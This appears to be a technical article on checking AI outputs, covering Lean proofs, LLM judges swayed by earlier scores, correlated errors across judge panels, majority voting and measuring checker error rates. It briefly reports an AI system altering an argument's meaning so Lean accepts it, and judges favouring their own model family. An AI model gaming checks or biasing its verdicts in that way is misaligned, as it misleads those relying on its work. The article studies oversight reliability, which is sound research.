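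In OpenAI's release, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Xena's author thinks OpenAI released some formal versions before they were finished. But a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code confirmed the main result.

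Checking the statement can be hard work too. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up some 5,600 lines of code. Xena reports having met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones, and gives the fact that Axiom's system managed to prove the statement as the best evidence that it is right. This is a reasonable argument for a theorem that claims a list is complete, because a wrong definition would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false. The argument would be much weaker if an error could make the statement trivial to prove.

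A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written English argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system may change the meaning of an argument to get Lean to accept the translation. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

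If the formal statement accurately expresses the theorem, a Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the written argument has a gap, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's method still has to check the written version. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though people can still settle what a particular theorem means.

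### Reporting the search and allowing no answer

When OpenAI published ten earlier proofs in the summer of 2026, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. The October release did include the number of problems tried. Vanderplas and colleagues likewise want forensic examiners to disclose the size of their searches, because nobody can judge a success without knowing how many chances there were for a false one.

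For best-of-N selection, a developer should report both the number of attempts at each problem and the number that the checker accepted. Together they give an estimate of how hard the problem was. With the checker from the earlier example, one would expect about 48 acceptances in 100 attempts if half the answers were right, 14 if a tenth were right and 5 if none were. A report that the checker accepted 5 answers out of 100 should therefore worry a reader, because that is what one would expect from 100 wrong answers. If *s* is the observed share of acceptances, the formula for *s* can be rearranged to estimate the chance that an attempt is right:

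$$p=\frac{s-f}{\tau-f}$$

The estimate is rough when *s* is close to *f*, and the false acceptance rate can vary widely between problems. A system that stops at the first accepted answer also has less evidence for the estimate, although a first acceptance after 40 attempts still suggests that the problem is hard.

A checker's standard for accepting an answer should depend on the difficulty of the problem and the number of attempts. Suppose a developer wants 90 percent of accepted answers to be right, and the checker accepts 90 percent of right answers. If one attempt in 10 is right, the checker can accept at most about 1 in 90 wrong answers. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, it can accept at most about 1 in 10,000.

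The number of attempts matters most when there may be no right answer to find. Keeping the chance of accepting any wrong answer below 5 percent requires a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 200 for 10 attempts and 1 in 2,000 for 100. A stricter threshold also rejects more right answers, as it does in face searches.

In one of Iyengar's experiments, the best threshold depended on the number of attempts. An AI agent repaired 32.5 percent of a set of software faults with one attempt at each. When the system submitted only repairs that a checker scored at 0.5 or above, the figure fell to 25.1 percent, because the checker rejected some good repairs and the agent had no second try. The best policy was no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This again assumes that a wrong repair is no worse than none. If a wrong repair could bring down a working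 system, a threshold might be worthwhile even for a single attempt.

The system also needs to be able to answer "none of these". A majority vote always submits something, and so does a rule that picks the highest score, much like a face search without a threshold. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting an answer is worthwhile only if the chance that it is right exceeds

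$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* equal to 4, the required success rate is 80 percent. Success on even the easier problem in the first table levels off at 67 percent, so the system should give no answer unless it has a better checker. A test that scores declining to answer the same as answering wrongly will discourage developers from building systems that decline.

A system can use a low acceptance rate to decide when to give up on a problem, but only if the checker rejects most wrong answers. If the checker accepts most wrong answers to a problem, the system quickly finds an answer that passes, and the problem looks easy. A second checker would then help only if it rejected wrong answers that the first one accepted.

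## AI checkers that see earlier verdicts or share errors

A second checker may accept the same wrong answers as the first because it has seen the first verdict and follows it. Developers can prevent this by hiding the verdict. But two checkers may also accept the same wrong answer without any contact because both find it convincing, and hiding the verdict doesn't prevent that.

### Judges that see an earlier score

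Many systems send an answer back for revision when a language-model judge scores it too low, then ask for a new score, often with the old score still in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old score affects the new one. Eight models scored the same 20 answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Five answers came from each of four tasks, which were summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In the other, the prompt also included an attempt number, a note that the answer was a revision, and a "prior score". The researchers had picked that score at random from the range below 4.0, the mark needed for acceptance, so it carried no information about the answer.

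| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, though barely for Gemma and the largest Llama. The drop averaged about 0.3 points in creative writing, factual questions and summarization, but only 0.05 in code review. Code may leave less room for opinion, but five answers of each type are too few to tell.

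In psychology, "anchoring" means that seeing a number shifts a person's later estimate towards it. Only some of the results here fit that definition. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.0 without the extra lines and about 4.4 with them, and the new score began with a 4 whether the earlier one was 1.0 or 3.9. This looks more like a general markdown for answers that had already failed. On a summarization task, though, a higher earlier score led to a higher new one. The attempt number may also have contributed, since it always appeared with the score.

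Because the earlier scores were all failing, the experiment shows how an old verdict can cause false alarms, but not whether a high earlier score leads to false acceptances. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to that question, using messages from a company's compliance system that people had sorted into three categories. A small model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these when it didn't see the small model's label, and 11.3 percent when it did. On 219 messages that the small model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent when the researchers showed it a wrong label for each.

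Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 as the judge: an instruction to assess each criterion step by step, and a warning to disregard earlier scores. On a summarization task, the old score lowered the new one by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. The warning worked better on the 219 messages, where accuracy was 74.4 percent with or without the wrong label. But on the messages that the small model had misclassified, seeing its label cut corrections from 29.7 to 22.5 percent despite the warning. Deleting the old verdict from the prompt is simpler and more reliable than asking the judge to ignore it.

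### Judges that see a discussion

When several AI agents discuss a question, a judge may see the discussion as well as the final answer. If the score drops after a discussion, the answer may have got worse, or the judge may have reacted to the discussion. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated these effects. A model answered a question, then answered it again after reading replies supposedly written by six people. The replies were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. Judges rated the second answer once with the replies in view and once without them.

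The replies changed the answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An automatic measure of support for the wrong claim rose from 14.2 percent without replies to 32.6 percent after six wrong replies, but fell only to 9.0 percent after six right ones.

Seeing the replies also changed how the models rated identical answers, but the direction depended on the model. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when it saw correct replies and lower ratings when it saw wrong ones. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse on the same questions, and Qwen's ratings hardly changed. The reverse pattern could arise if correct replies make an answer's faults easier to see and wrong replies make a mistaken answer look normal, but the analysis didn't account for whether each answer agreed with the replies. Averaging the ratings across such judges could completely hide the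 replies' influence.

These models weren't good judges even when they judged blind. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 to 97.5 percent of answers known to be right when they had the correct answer for comparison, but to only 73.3 percent when they didn't. A judge therefore needs evidence about the question, but developers should hide other people's or models' opinions of the answer. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate an answer blind and then report whether the discussion changes the rating, which resembles the staged disclosure some forensic laboratories use.

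### What blinding leaves behind

Blinding prevented some repeated errors on the compliance messages, but most remained. Of the 222 messages that the small model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label to 81.5 percent when it could see that label and 65.8 percent when it couldn't. These messages were probably harder than average, and some of the human labels may be doubtful, but the purpose of a second checker is to catch the first one's errors.

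*QED* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that writes mathematical proofs. When one session both wrote and checked a proof, it tended to accept its own arguments. The developers moved the checking to a separate call to the same model, without the earlier reasoning, but the checker still often missed subtle flaws.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured the effect on 30 pieces of code, documentation and scripts, all written by one model and containing 150 planted errors in total. The model's score, which balances errors found against false alarms, rose only from 27.1 to 28.6 percent when it reviewed its work in a fresh session instead of the original conversation. That difference could easily be due to chance.

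Two fresh-session reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by the original model and one by a different model together found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

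In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the errors of nine judges from seven model families overlap. The main task was language inference, where a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

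Kohli scored each judge's errors as 1 and right answers as 0, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' scores. A correlation of 0 means one judge's error doesn't help predict whether the other is wrong too, and 1 means they always err on the same items. The average correlation was 0.391.

The *effective number of votes* converts this correlation into a number of independent judges. Suppose that *k* judges are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have correlation φ. From item to item, the share of judges who are wrong then varies as much as it would with this many independent judges:

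$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Kohli's panel of nine judges, with a correlation of 0.391, is equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Five judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.95. Adding more judges with this correlation can't raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated panels whose judges made the same kinds of errors as the real ones but voted independently. The simulation accounted for item difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed.

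| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

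The panel never clearly beat its best member, although identifying that member requires labelled examples. Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Even unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. In the main test, all nine judges chose the same label for 319 sentence pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9 percent. If their votes had been independent, only about 1 in 5,000 unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Every judge was wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent votes would have produced less than one such case.

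A judge counts as wrong here if it disagrees with the most common human label, and some of the sentences are ambiguous. On 22 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen that label. Doubtful labels exaggerate the correlation, because good judges will all be marked wrong on the same pairs, but they can't account for most of it. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, and on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers, they were equivalent to 1.99.

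Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of 100, which treats annotators as interchangeable and removes any mistakes that particular people tend to share. The answers counted as correct also came from that pool, which favours the humans. The estimate is a reason to study real human panels, but it doesn't establish that people's errors are less correlated.

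The effective number of votes measures how much judges' errors overlap and does not directly measure accuracy. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, 21 judge set-ups amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel was still more accurate than any single set-up.

### Whether better or different models help

Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Flawed questions may explain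 some of this. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the same "wrong" answer, and such questions make up more of the remaining errors as models improve.

More similar errors don't necessarily mean more shared ones, since better models also make fewer errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If two judges wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

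$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two judges each accept 30 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then 15.3 percent of false claims get past both. If two better judges each accept 10 percent but their errors have a correlation of 0.6, 6.4 percent get past both. The better pair lets through fewer false claims, but its second judge catches only 36 percent of the first one's mistakes, compared with 49 percent for the weaker pair.

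Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims. They read each model's verdict both from its output and from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Errors were at least as correlated between two models' probes (0.28) as between their outputs (0.25). The probes' errors should have been less correlated if the models had reached the same wrong outputs by different internal routes. Two probes both accepted 9.1 percent of false claims, compared with 13.3 percent for two outputs after an adjustment for the outputs' bias toward yes, but only because the probes were more accurate.

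Pairing models from different families didn't help much either. With the same type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. These models all judged fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

AI systems with very different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the 84 items where one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer, three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent.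 For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

Many of Jev's confident errors were on items where human raters had disagreed, so doubtful labels probably explain part of the overlap. The overlap still limits what the two kinds of judge can achieve together. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems in which a decision model settled the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language-model judge. These systems saved money, but none with a low-priced judge as backup beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight.

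### When majority voting lowers precision

A majority vote makes the more likely verdict even more likely. If each of nine independent judges has a 30 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer, the majority will accept it 10 percent of the time. If each has a 70 percent chance, the majority will accept it 90 percent of the time. Compared with a single judge, voting therefore catches more of the wrong answers that few judges would accept but misses more of those that most would accept.

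Iyengar gives the exact condition under which this does harm. Let *T*ₖ be the share of right answers to a problem that a majority of *k* judgements accepts, and *F*ₖ the share of wrong answers. With many attempts at the problem, voting lowers precision compared with a single judgement when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Voting lowers precision when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. If voting raised false acceptances from 10 to 11 percent and correct acceptances from 50 to 90 percent, precision would improve despite the rise in false acceptances.

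Iyengar drew each judgement at random from a pool of eight language models. On 500 MATH problems, replacing one judgement with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent (a factor of 1.026) and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent (a factor of 1.052). If half of all attempts were right, precision would fall from 64.7 to 64.1 percent. This tiny loss disappears if precision is averaged over individual problems, but the eight extra judgements brought no benefit. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

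On the science questions in GPQA, voting cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised correct acceptances by 7 percent. With voting, the system submitted the right answer up to 4.8 percentage points more often. A developer can't tell which of these situations applies without testing the judges on answers known to be right or wrong.

If accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, a panel can accept only what every judge accepts. Adding a judge to the panel can never let more wrong answers through, though it usually rejects more right ones. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tried this on database queries written by AI. Small unanimous panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still passed many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were used. Unanimity can't remove errors that every judge makes, as Kohli's 29 wrong unanimous verdicts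 show.

### Comparison with fingerprint examiners

No second examiner repeated a false match in the FBI's 2011 and 2025 fingerprint tests, while language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. This evidence is too weak to show that people make independent mistakes and models don't, because the two fingerprint tests produced few false matches and included no highly deceptive pair. When examiners do meet such a pair, as in the Chinese proficiency test, they also repeat each other's errors.

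Kohli's judges were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of sentence pairs, while examiners wrongly matched 0.1 or 0.2 percent of nonmated pairs. At the judges' error rates, even independent judges would often be wrong on the same pairs. Examiners could also answer "inconclusive", while Kohli's judges had to choose a label.

Correlations are fairer to compare, and false exclusions are common enough to calculate one. In the 2011 test, examiners wrongly excluded 5.3 percent of true sources, and two examiners would both have done so an estimated 0.85 percent of the time. The formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives a correlation of about 0.11, well below the 0.39 for Kohli's judges. This suggests that a second examiner adds more than a second model does. But these correlations depend on the mix of easy and hard items, and the researchers chose a different mix for each test, so a proper test would give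 people and models the same items.

### How to arrange a second check

A model is easier to blind than a person because a new call to a model contains only what the developer puts into it. The developer should leave out earlier scores and verdicts and keep the evidence. For example, *OpenSkill* (2026) describes a checking session that can open the files another session produced but can't access that session's conversation, reasoning or code.

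When an earlier verdict comes with reasons worth considering, the system can record the judge's blind judgement, then show the judge the earlier verdict and record a second judgement. The blind judgement remains usable as a separate opinion, and the difference between the two judgements shows how far the earlier verdict changed the judge's view.

Developers choosing the second checker should measure how much its errors overlap with the first one's, rather than assume that checkers from different companies make different errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had 0.16. It still matters whether the checker is from the same family as the model that wrote the answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that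 judges from four model families all favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

A low correlation between two checkers' errors isn't enough if the second checker is inaccurate. Suppose the first checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers. If the second accepts 5 percent and the correlation is 0.4, both will accept 3.1 percent of wrong answers. If the second accepts 20 percent and the correlation is only 0.1, both will accept 3.2 percent. The most useful figure is therefore the share of the first checker's false acceptances that the second rejects.

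If all the available models accept the same wrong answers, developers need a different kind of check, such as running the code, applying formal rules or asking a person. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested running the code on 3,241 short programs. A panel of seven judges from seven companies judged 82.4 percent of the programs correctly. When the vote was 4 to 3, Shu replaced one of the four majority votes with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. Accuracy rose to 85.6 percent, although test results replaced a vote on only 16 percent of programs. Following the tests alone would have raised accuracy to 87.6 percent.

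These figures overstate the tests' accuracy, because the full set of tests also defined which programs were correct. A correct program therefore could never fail, whereas in practice a faulty test might reject one. But running a program has an advantage over reading it, because a persuasive explanation can't change the result.

Developers also have to decide which answers get the extra check. Checking only the answers on which the judges disagree misses the errors they share. In Shu's experiment, 370 of the panel's 569 errors came when the vote was not close. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead checks acceptances with a high risk of shared error against outside evidence.

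Some shared errors can be detected without outside evidence. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, there is no contradiction and the method misses the error. In tests on model outputs, again adjusted for the tendency to say yes, the method caught between 30 and 78 percent of shared false acceptances, depending on the dataset. To find the rest, somebody has to check a sample of the answers that every judge accepted.

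## Measuring the error rate of an AI checker

Developers can measure a checker's error rate much as researchers measure a fingerprint examiner's, by giving it outputs they know to be right or wrong and counting its mistakes. Software makes part of this easier, because a checker can judge thousands of test items overnight without getting tired. The hard part is finding items that have a certain correct verdict and that are as misleading as the errors the checker will meet in use.

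### Building the test

The developer starts with a random sample of the outputs that reach the checker in normal use, and experts label each one right or wrong. This is a slow way to collect wrong outputs. If 1 output in 100 is wrong, experts have to label about 300,000 to find 3,000 wrong ones, and many of those 3,000 may be easy to reject.

The test therefore also needs near-misses, which are wrong outputs that closely resemble right ones. One way to make them is to change a single detail in a correct output. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) did this with runs by AI agents that look up laboratory results and order drugs in a test copy of hospital records. From 193 correct runs, Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies with one error each, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a missing blood test. Another 60 copies had harmless changes, to show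 whether a checker was reacting to signs of editing rather than to errors.

Six language models then judged the originals and the faulty copies separately. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 percent of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty runs whose final answer had not changed. If the test had included only faulty runs, the judges would have appeared to catch about half of such errors, when they couldn't detect them at all. When the judges could also see the agent's actions and the records it had retrieved, they flagged faulty runs about 75 percentage points more often than correct ones.

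Experts should decide the correct verdict before they see the checker's. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which annotators judged web-browsing agents' runs blind, then again after reading a checker's verdict. The annotators changed 16.6 percent of their judgements about whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The checker may have pointed out real failures, or the annotators may have deferred to it. Without the blind judgements, nobody would know how far the checker had influenced the labels used to score it.

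Test items can also be defective. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test in which language models wrote false answers in Turkish, and a wrong setting cut many of them off after a few words. One judge then seemed to pick the true answer only 64 percent of the time in Turkish, compared with 96 percent in English. The gap persisted when the test grew from 50 items to 500. Ballı found the fault only by reading the raw answers, and correcting the setting eliminated the gap. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything. A program can at least confirm that each near-miss made by editing differs from its original.

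Nothing in the test should hint at the right verdict. Test items need neutral names and a random order, and the instructions should be the same as in live work, because a hint can prompt the checker to search for errors. In a small chemistry pilot, Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, found that ChatGPT identified three of five planted errors when asked to evaluate a result in the ordinary way. It identified the other two only after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong.

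The results should include undecided answers, for the same reasons as with fingerprint examiners, and separate easy items from hard ones. Here is an invented example:

| Test items | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong outputs | 2 | 990 | 8 | 0.2% false acceptances |
| Near-misses | 50 | 110 | 40 | 25% false acceptances |
| Ordinary right outputs | 960 | 20 | 20 | 2% false alarms |
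| Unusual but right outputs | 130 | 50 | 20 | 25% false alarms |

The overall false acceptance rate is 4.3 percent, but a developer could make it almost anything between 0.2 and 25 percent by changing the number of near-misses.

### How many items it takes

If a checker's false acceptance rate is *f*, the chance that it rejects all of *n* independent wrong outputs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This chance is 5 percent when *f* is about 3/*n*. A checker that rejects all *n* wrong outputs therefore has a false acceptance rate below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence.

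| Wrong outputs in the test, all rejected | Upper limit on the false acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To claim a false acceptance rate below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs to test the checker on about 3,000 wrong outputs and find that it accepts none of them. If it accepts one, the developer needs about 4,700 wrong outputs, and if it accepts two, about 6,300.

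A good checker can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 items without a mistake. If a developer runs a new test after each failure, that creates another hidden search. A checker whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 passes one such test 5 percent of the time, and at least one of ten tests 40 percent of the time. The developer's report should therefore include the failed tests.

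The 3/*n* limit also assumes that the items are independent. Suppose a developer makes 3,000 near-misses by editing 300 correct outputs in ten ways each, and the checker's errors on copies of the same original have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the 3,000 items count as only about 810 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to nearly 0.4 percent. Running the checker on the same item several times adds even less information, because it mainly measures the checker's consistency.

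### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often report the share of outputs a checker accepts as if it were the share that are right. The formula used earlier to estimate a problem's difficulty from its acceptances, *p* = (*s* − *f*)/(τ − *f*), also corrects this figure. Here *s* is the share of all outputs the checker accepts and *p* is the share that are right. As before, *f* is the share of wrong outputs it accepts and τ is the share of right outputs it accepts.

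*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a checker that accepts 90 percent of right outputs and 30 percent of wrong ones. If this checker passes 60 percent of a system's outputs, 50 percent are actually right, and if it passes 84 percent, 90 percent are right. The pass rate overstates the system's accuracy when the true figure is below 75 percent and understates it when the true figure is above 75 percent.

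The corrected figure is only as good as the estimates of *f* and τ. If these come from *m*₀ wrong and *m*₁ right test items, and the checker has judged a very large number of outputs, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

$$\pm\frac{1.96}{\tau-f}\sqrt{\frac{p^2\,\tau(1-\tau)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

With 100 test items of each kind, the corrected estimate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, and running the checker on more outputs can't reduce it.

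The correction divides by τ − *f*, so it becomes unstable when that difference is small. If the checker accepts 90 percent of right outputs and 80 percent of wrong ones, the same 200 test items give a margin of about 49 points, which is too wide to be useful. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting τ − *f* so that readers can judge whether to trust the correction.

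The formula can also return a negative number if the observed rate is below the checker's own error rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a classifier that wrongly marked 3.2 percent of dissimilar pairs as similar. Whenever it marked less than 3.2 percent of pairs as similar, the researchers set the corrected figure to zero.

Even when the correction is stable, having experts label outputs directly may work better. In the first example, labelling 200 random outputs would estimate the pass rate to within about 7 points, compared with 9 points if the same number of labels were used to test the checker. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared the two methods for 56 pairs of models, in which one model checked the other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even under ideal assumptions, using the checker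 reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images.

In one example from Choi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81 percent of the questions, so a checker that accepted everything would have been nearly as accurate. A weak checker may still help stop individual wrong outputs, which labelling a random sample can't do.

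### What recent audits found

Rosset and colleagues tested two existing checkers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, and their own Universal Verifier against expert labels on 140 web-browsing runs.

| Checker | Model | False acceptances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
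| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

The Universal Verifier's false acceptance rate of 1 percent is uncertain because the published figures imply that only about 60 of the runs had failed. Even zero false acceptances in 60 failed runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to 5 percent. On a second set of 106 runs, the measured rate was 8 percent.

Rosset and colleagues then treated the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct for nearly 3,000 further runs on three benchmarks. The checkers that came with those benchmarks accepted between 23 and 72 percent of the runs that the Universal Verifier called failures. These figures are probably too high, since the Universal Verifier also rejects about a third of real successes. On one benchmark, the Universal Verifier passed 23 percent of runs by a small agent called Fara-7B, but the correction formula gives a true success rate of about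 33 percent. The benchmark checker's false acceptance rate would then be about 17 percent instead of the reported 25, assuming the checker accepts real successes at the same rate whether or not the Universal Verifier accepts them.

For GPT-5 on another benchmark, the same correction gives a success rate of 104 percent. Chance may explain this, because the false alarm rate comes from only about 80 successful runs. The Universal Verifier may also be less strict with GPT-5 than with Fara-7B, the agent in the human-labelled runs.

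The worst result comes from computer networks. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studied AI agents that reconfigure routers, and a checker that decides whether the change worked by reading a dossier of measurements taken afterwards. Zhang, Huang and Qiu made 24 altered versions of six sound dossiers, adding one defect to each version, such as an outdated reading or one that a later reading contradicted. Two language models accepted all 24, and each gave the same verdict every time it judged a given dossier. A simple rule-based program rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound ones.

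The program's perfect score is weak evidence of its general ability, because the researchers wrote its rules for the same four kinds of defect that they planted. The 24 dossiers also come from only six situations, and one of the models was small. Still, developers have little reason to rely on a language model to find a defect that they can define precisely. In the hospital study, the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs with a missing laboratory check, while a rule-based program and language-model judges together caught 97 percent of the planted errors. The rules in that study also covered much the same kinds of error that Ghafouri had planted.

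Written rules can improve language-model checkers too, but mainly the ones that are too strict. *VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge if a value that an AI system had extracted from a solar-cell paper meant the same as the value experts had recorded. Without rules, many models rejected correct values because of different units or synonyms. With rules that listed the acceptable variations, three commercial models disagreed with the experts on only a few decisions in a thousand. In three of four model families, the smallest model with rules beat the largest without them.

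Nearly every verdict the rules changed went from rejection to acceptance. Two models that already accepted too many wrong values didn't improve. An overall accuracy figure could easily hide this. About 89 percent of the pairs the models compared were equivalent, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored about 89 percent.

A good judge also doesn't help if the system ignores its verdict. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, audited the automatic quality gate of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate flagged none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the gate didn't use the judge's scores or notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke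 a fixed rule. A test should therefore score the final decision, which may differ from the judge's opinion. No correction formula can help with such a gate, because it accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, which makes τ − *f* zero.

### Planted errors in live work

A test before launch can't show that a checker still works months later. Houston's laboratory slips test cases into its examiners' normal work, and developers can do the same by planting outputs with known errors among live ones. This is much easier in software because developers don't have to fake police forms. The developer has to keep a secret list of the planted outputs and remove those outputs after the checker's verdict, so that any the checker misses don't reach users.

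Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose planting errors in verified work to test the human reviewers as well. Reviewers judge some cases with the checker's help and others without it. For each condition, the organization calculates a sensitivity score,

$$d'=z(\text{share of errors caught})-z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The score includes false alarms because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise look perfect.

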